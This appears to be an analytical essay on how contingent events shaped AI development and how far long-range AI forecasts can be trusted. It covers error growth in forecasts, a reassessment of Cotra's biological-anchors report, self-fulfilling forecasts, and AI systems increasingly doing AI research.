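Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked them first, second and third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Three weeks earlier it had ranked another Google model first. If any one of the three companies had closed on 1 November, its customers could have found a model nearly as good elsewhere by the end of the month.

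The company's closure in 2023 could still have mattered. The three companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products, so, as with the reasoning models, similar results are weak evidence that each could have got there alone. Release dates also don't show when each company reached a given ability, because a company can hold back a finished model, as Anthropic did with its first Claude for about a year.

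Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed models. On 3 December 2026 the best open model on Artificial Analysis's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If any company withdrew, or even all three leaders, the open models would remain available, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. But developers of open models learn from the closed ones, and without anyone ahead of them they would probably take much longer than a few months to make the next advance.

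Moonshot is also an unusually clear case of one company's choice changing a result. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), which means it failed twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have.

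The previous model had scored 33%. General progress added 57.5 points, and Moonshot's decision removed 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The decision had a real effect, but a much smaller one than the trend it opposed. That effect may also be partly reversible, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing material. The decision also bound only Moonshot, and a person who wants help with an attack will look for whichever available model is best at it. One developer's restraint therefore protects the public only to the extent that other developers also show restraint.

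### Date, design, leadership and use

The delays estimated above for GPT-3 and ChatGPT should not be added together. If GPT-3 had come out in 2022, researchers would have spent the extra time improving chips, data and training methods, so the step from GPT-3 to a chatbot would have taken less time. If nobody had founded OpenAI, AI development would probably have been one or two years behind by the end of 2022. The gap might have widened for a while after that, because the success of ChatGPT brought in much of the money that later models needed.

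OpenAI had little effect on the basic design, since it took the transformer from Google, which was already training large ones on text. It may have had more influence on which abilities arrived first. If OpenAI had kept to the plan in its early emails, or if DeepMind had led the field with its game-playing programs, AI systems that take actions might have become useful before conversational ones.

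Small events had a much larger effect on who leads. Two of the three leading companies in November 2026 came from the venture Altman proposed in May 2015. OpenAI is that venture, and people who left it founded Anthropic. Musk's AI company, xAI, also grew out of the quarrels at OpenAI. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, or if Musk had gained the control of OpenAI he wanted in 2017, the technology might well be almost as advanced today, with quite different people in charge of it.

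How people use AI is the hardest of the four to judge, because there are indexes of capability but none of caution. But a single company often made the decisions in this area. Google and Anthropic each held back a working chatbot, and one competitor's release changed what both did. Restraint seems fragile if one company can end it, and so does a race that one company started, although it would take more than one company to stop it.

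## Whether dependence on small events limits long-range AI forecasts

One argument against long-range AI forecasts is that small events decide how AI develops and nobody can foresee them, so nobody can forecast the AI of 2040. For example, hardly anyone, even at OpenAI, foresaw what the release of ChatGPT would do.

Small events are unforeseeable almost by definition, because Arthur defined them as events outside the observer's model. He added that an observer with infinitely detailed knowledge could presumably work out the result in advance. A better model can include some events that a cruder one leaves out, but no forecaster's model includes them all.

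Small events are much less of a problem for predicting when AI will reach a given level of capability than for predicting which company will lead. Without OpenAI, for example, AI development would probably have been a year or two behind by the end of 2022, but different companies would be leading it.

A forecast can succeed even when small events matter and nobody can foresee them, provided their effects cancel out. A casino, for example, can predict its yearly profit quite well without being able to predict a single spin of a roulette wheel. Unforeseen small events limit long-range AI forecasts only if their effects add up or grow, and how fast they grow determines how far ahead a forecast is worth making.

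### How fast errors grow

Under sensitive dependence, errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster knows the present state of AI to within one part in 1,000, and the error doubles every six months. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so after five years the error is as large as the quantity itself and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely buys another ten doublings, which is only five more years. In general, if the initial error is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the quantity and doubles every $T$ years, the forecast lasts for

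$$T \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ \text{years.}$$

Errors grow much more slowly in a random walk around a known trend. Each year brings a good or bad shock with a lasting effect. For example, a shortage that makes chips 10% more expensive this year keeps them 10% above their previous price trend unless later good shocks offset it. Because good and bad shocks partly cancel, the typical error grows only with the square root of time. It is twice as large after four years as after one, and four times as large after 16.

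Other processes return to their trend after each shock, so the typical error stays the same however far ahead the forecast goes. A long-range forecast can even be easier than a short-range one. In Page's Balancing Process, where each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour, the next draw depends on recent draws, but the long-run mixture is always half and half.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out what happens when the forecaster has to estimate the trend from past data. If the shocks have a typical yearly size of $K$, the typical error $\tau$ years ahead is

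$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from having the trend slightly wrong, and it grows faster. The two are equal when $\tau = m$, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that point, ignorance of the trend does more damage than all the accidents still to come.

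This table gives the typical error as a multiple of the error after one year:

| Process | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive dependence, error doubling every six months | 256 | 262,144 | 275 billion |
| Random walk, trend estimated from five yearly changes | 2.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Random walk, trend known | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Return to a known trend | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the first row describe only how quickly the forecast becomes useless, because real errors stop growing once the forecast is no better than a guess. The last row applies only if the trend is known. If the forecaster has its slope wrong, the error grows in proportion to time, even when every shock fades.

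### What the record of technology costs shows

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each possible past date, they estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes, made forecasts, and compared them with the costs that followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, the errors grew with time about as a random walk predicts. The random walk also gave better forecasts on average than a fixed trend with fading shocks.

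So in this record, accidents have lasting effects on the cost of a technology, but those effects don't grow over time. Some trends did break abruptly. Farmer and Lafond left those breaks in the data and found that they weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Transistors show how this affects dates. Over a 38-year record, their cost fell by about 39% a year, and a typical yearly shock moved it by about a quarter. At that rate, the cost falls about 22,000-fold in 20 years. If a forecaster knows the trend, accumulated shocks would typically make a 20-year cost forecast wrong by a factor of 2.9. Because the cost falls so fast, it would still reach a given level only about two years earlier or later than forecast. If the forecaster has to estimate the trend from only five yearly changes, the typical error in the date is nearly five years.

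Fast-improving technologies also had larger shocks, but a shock of a given size delays them less than it delays slower ones, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Based on Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a 20-year forecast with a known trend would typically miss the date by about four years, whether costs fall by 10% or 40% a year.

This may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, and a forecaster in 1960 could not have known which ones to drop. One of the 13 was nuclear power. Its costs rose, and for decades experts' forecasts of them were too low by a factor of about three. Second, the data are costs in dollars, and nobody has an equally good unit for what an AI system can do.

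Agreement between two forecasting methods is weak reassurance when both draw on the same history. The main alternative to extrapolating over time is Wright's law, which predicts cost from how much of the product manufacturers have made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors are in the same direction and of similar size.

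### A late start and a slower pace

Exponential growth is easy to mistake for sensitive dependence. Suppose AI capability doubles every six months in two histories, but an accident delays one of them by a year. Capability in the other history is then always four times as high, and the absolute gap keeps widening. Yet the delayed history reaches every milestone one year late. A forecaster in 2020 who predicted some capability for 2040 but did not foresee the delay would see that capability arrive in 2041.

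Unlike a one-time delay, an error in the growth rate matters more the further ahead one looks. If the doubling time is seven months instead of six, a target 20 doublings away moves from 10 years away to 11.7, and one 40 doublings away moves from 20 years to 23.3. For any target more than 12 doublings away, the extra month per doubling pushes the date back by more than a one-time delay of a year would.

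A small event that changes the pace of AI development can therefore upset a long-range forecast of dates, but only if the change lasts. If an event lengthens the doubling time from six months to seven for three years and the old pace then returns, the field ends up only about five months late. The success of ChatGPT drew in a great deal of money and may have raised the pace. For that to matter in 2040, the extra money must keep arriving or have bought something that continues to speed up research.

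### Knowing that one will win without knowing which

In Arthur's example of an island with its first cars, a dog running into the road could decide which side everyone ends up driving on. An observer can't predict which side, but can safely predict that all the drivers will keep to the same one within a few years.

The same is true of Arthur's two evenly matched technologies. Before anyone has chosen between them, an observer can be certain that one will win, but has only a one in two chance of guessing which. Even when one technology is halfway to the lead it needs to win, the chance of guessing correctly is only three in four.

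Elon Musk's 2018 forecast for OpenAI was badly wrong about the company, but right that competing would take billions of dollars a year. Someone who knew nothing about OpenAI could still have correctly forecast that a few organisations with very large budgets would train the strongest models.

### Popper's argument

*The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), by the philosopher Karl Popper, gives a reason to doubt long-range forecasts that does not depend on accidents. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper meant the argument to apply to any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine.

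Popper's argument that we can't predict the growth of knowledge seems to fit AI especially well, since progress in AI consists mostly of new knowledge. For example, nobody in 2010 could have described the transformer without inventing it.

The usual reply is that people can often put limits on the date of a discovery without knowing its content. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, though he did not know how engineers would make the chips of 2010. Yudkowsky similarly expected advanced AI before 2050. He argued that by then either current methods would have succeeded or researchers tired of waiting would have found better ones, though he did not say what those would be.

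This reply answers Popper's argument about content, but it does not prove that a trend will continue. Moore's prediction would have failed if engineers had run out of ideas, and whether they would run out was itself a question about future knowledge. The reason to expect more ideas is that engineers have kept having them. This is ordinary evidence of the kind that Farmer and Lafond collected, and it can mislead.

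Bounds also give little information about a technology's design or use. Someone in 1935 might have guessed that physicists would find a way to release atomic energy within 50 years, but that guess would not have helped them foresee light-water reactors or the Cold War.

### The biological-anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is one of the best-documented long-range forecasts of AI. Cotra, then at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

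Cotra first estimated how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so the report used several comparisons with biology, called "anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and the most demanding used all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Cotra then estimated how fast the price of computing, the amount companies would spend, and the efficiency of training methods would change. The forecast is the date when companies can afford the computing power they need for the training. The central estimate was the early 2050s.

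Holden Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the report on much the same grounds as the reply to Popper. Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date.

By 2026 most people in the field expected such AI much sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, examines where the forecast went wrong. According to the post, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while the report had forecast 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* compares newer data with Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's work, and finds a wider gap, with expected growth of about 2.5-fold a year and actual growth of 12-fold.

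The distance to cover was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed is the logarithm of a trillion divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (expected, *Takeoff speeds update*) | 30 |
| 3.6-fold (expected, Astral Codex Ten) | 22 |
| 10.7-fold (actual, Astral Codex Ten) | 12 |
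| 12-fold (actual, *Takeoff speeds update*) | 11 |

These dates are based on constant growth, which Cotra did not expect, so they are not the report's own. But they show that the misjudged rate is enough to explain an error of ten to twenty years.

The anchors, which drew most of the ridicule, mattered much less. Over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematodes, which are tiny worms. But at the actual rate of growth, even a thousandfold error in the amount of computing required moves the forecast date by only about three years. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds every year, while the required amount enters the calculation only once.

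### Accident or misjudged trend?

According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The estimate was based mainly on one study of six image-recognition models over seven years, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate than the study had found, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear tests. Cotra also acknowledged having spent less time on this part of the report than on any other.

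Using the study's rate unchanged would have helped only a little. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. Replacing 30% with that rate raises the expected growth from 3.6-fold to about 4.7-fold and shortens the wait from 22 years to 18. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the study measured progress on a task that had become easy, recognising photographs as well as the best program of 2012.

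No accident considered so far is large enough to explain an error of this size. Without GPT-3, the date would probably have moved by ten months to two years, and without the transformer, by perhaps a few years. ChatGPT also did little harm to the spending forecast, the part of the report it should have affected most. It appeared two years after the report and set off an investment boom that Cotra could not have foreseen in detail, yet Astral Codex Ten finds that the report came fairly close on how fast spending would grow.

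Accidents and trends are harder to tell apart for methods. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured progress in algorithms to the transformer, whose benefit grew as companies used more computing power. The fast trend that Cotra missed may therefore have depended heavily on one invention. But the transformer was already three years old in 2020. Cotra could not see how much it would help at a larger scale, which was a fact about the technology rather than a later accident.

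*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that only one number was wrong. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on each answer, as reasoning models do. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier numbered GPT models had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, Cotra's method measured the wrong quantity after 2024. Alexander thinks the change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also concludes that test-time scaling mattered less than people had believed. In any case, several companies found similar ways to train reasoning models within months, so it is hard to call the change an accident.

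Nobody can yet check the date Cotra forecast, because the world economy has not been transformed and 2050 is 24 years away. In reassessing the forecast, Cotra and her critics have checked only the growth rates that went into it. The later forecasts, which give earlier dates, could also turn out to be wrong.

Still, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that predictions about software engineering made in January for the whole of 2026 already seemed much too cautious. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes raising the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. If accidents were the main source of error, some would have made progress slower than forecast, so repeated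 underestimates suggest that forecasters misjudged the trend. These errors are not fully independent evidence, though, because the forecasters read one another's work and use much of the same data.

A better forecast in 2020 would have needed a wider range more than better knowledge of events. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety laboratory Apollo Research, criticised it for treating the rates of improvement as single fixed numbers. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* uses the same model with other inputs and puts the most likely period at 2025 to 2040. Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests how wide the range should have been. In a 30-year forecast based on seven years of data, uncertainty about the trend adds more than four times as much to the squared error as future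 shocks do.

Choosing the wrong shape for a trend can damage a forecast as much as choosing the wrong rate. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives two examples. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal output, assumed that growth would never slow and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis expected the spread of the internet to slow sooner than it did. He fitted an S-shaped curve that leveled off at about 72% of people, but internet use in the United States has passed 92%.

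### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about AI can change how AI develops, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If investors believe a technology is coming soon, they fund the research that produces it. Chip companies treated Moore's law as a schedule and planned their factories around it, which helped make it true.

Fisher and Severini apply this to the belief that general AI is inevitable. They trace the argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the rewards of building superintelligent machines would make people stop at nothing to be first. Everyone who believes this has a reason to start early, and each new competitor gives the others another reason. They conclude that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

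OpenAI fits this account well, since Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI was part of his reason for proposing the company. But Fisher and Severini rely on what people wrote and do not measure how much the belief sped up AI development. Even without that belief, companies would have competed because AI products make money.

How much an expectation of early AI can speed up development by itself depends on how strongly people respond to it. Suppose AI would take 20 years if nobody expected it sooner, and would arrive six months earlier for each year sooner that people expected it. If everyone expects it in 10 years, it will take 15. As people notice this, they revise their forecast to 15 years and put in less effort, so AI will take 17.5 years, and further revisions move it back towards 20. The expectation of early AI fades, although any chip factories built in the meantime remain.

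Now suppose that expecting AI one year sooner brings it forward by 18 months. If the forecast is 18 years, AI arrives in 17. If the forecast is then revised to 17 years, AI arrives in 15.5, and each further revision moves the date closer until a limit such as the supply of chips stops it. Here, an influential forecast that is slightly too early is a small event with a very large effect. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

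Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. When Richard Seed announced in January 1998 that he would clone a human being, President Clinton called within days for a law against it. A forecast that AI will cause some disaster may likewise lead people to take precautions that prevent it, which makes the forecast look wrong. Forecasts of a distant date also affect what people do. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* suggests that Cotra's report probably led people trying to make AI safe to make worse decisions, because they planned for a later date than they should have.

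These effects most disrupt forecasts of how people will use and govern AI, because laws and company policies can change within months of a warning. They disrupt forecasts of timing less, because chip factories take years to build even if people believe the forecast.

### AI that does AI research

All the calculations so far assume that the pace of progress doesn't depend on who is ahead. That assumption could stop holding as AI systems do more AI research. A company with a better model could use it to build the next one sooner, so a small lead might grow.

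Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them three months behind the other, and the first doubling of capability takes six months. After that, each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more:

| Each doubling takes | Years until the leader completes 20 doublings | Leader's advantage at the start | Leader's advantage when the follower completes 20 doublings |
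|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 4.4 | 1.4 times | 33 times |
| The same time | 10 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% more time | 29 | 1.4 times | 1.05 times |

The follower stays exactly three months behind in every row, but if each doubling comes faster than the last, those three months cover more and more progress. An accident that puts one company slightly ahead, such as a researcher's choice of employer, could then give it an overwhelming advantage. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the same accident soon stops mattering.

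The table also shows that the largest uncertainty about the date comes from the feedback, not from accidents. Depending on the feedback, the same 20 doublings take from 4.4 to 29 years. Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures that match the rows, in which innovations outpace bottlenecks, keep pace with them, or fall behind. They cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which favours the bottom row. But those economists studied human researchers, and companies can add AI researchers much faster than universities can train people.

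Measurements from 2026 show AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

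AI can do a large share of research without speeding it up much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. One likely reason for the larger speed-up is that people also use AI in the work they lead themselves. Google DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up from AI research.

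Bottlenecks also show up in OpenAI's results. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A project that needs both kinds of work will have to wait for people to do the second. But reliability matters more in long projects. If a project needs five tasks in a row and each succeeds 46% of the time, agents finish it unaided about 2% of the time. At March's rate, which was half as high, they would have finished it 0.06% of the time, so doubling the success rate on single tasks made success on the whole project 32 times as likely.

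None of these figures shows whether small leads are growing, because each is one company's report of its own progress. Companies also lose their leads when staff change jobs and rivals study released models, which the table leaves out. Three companies released nearly equal models in November 2026, which is some evidence that leads were not yet growing quickly, although the companies may have had stronger models they had not released.

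A direct test would track, over several years, how far the second-place company's best model is behind the leader's, including unreleased models. It should measure the gap in capability as well as in months, since the leader's advantage can grow rapidly even if the lag stays at three months. Only the companies have the data to run this test.
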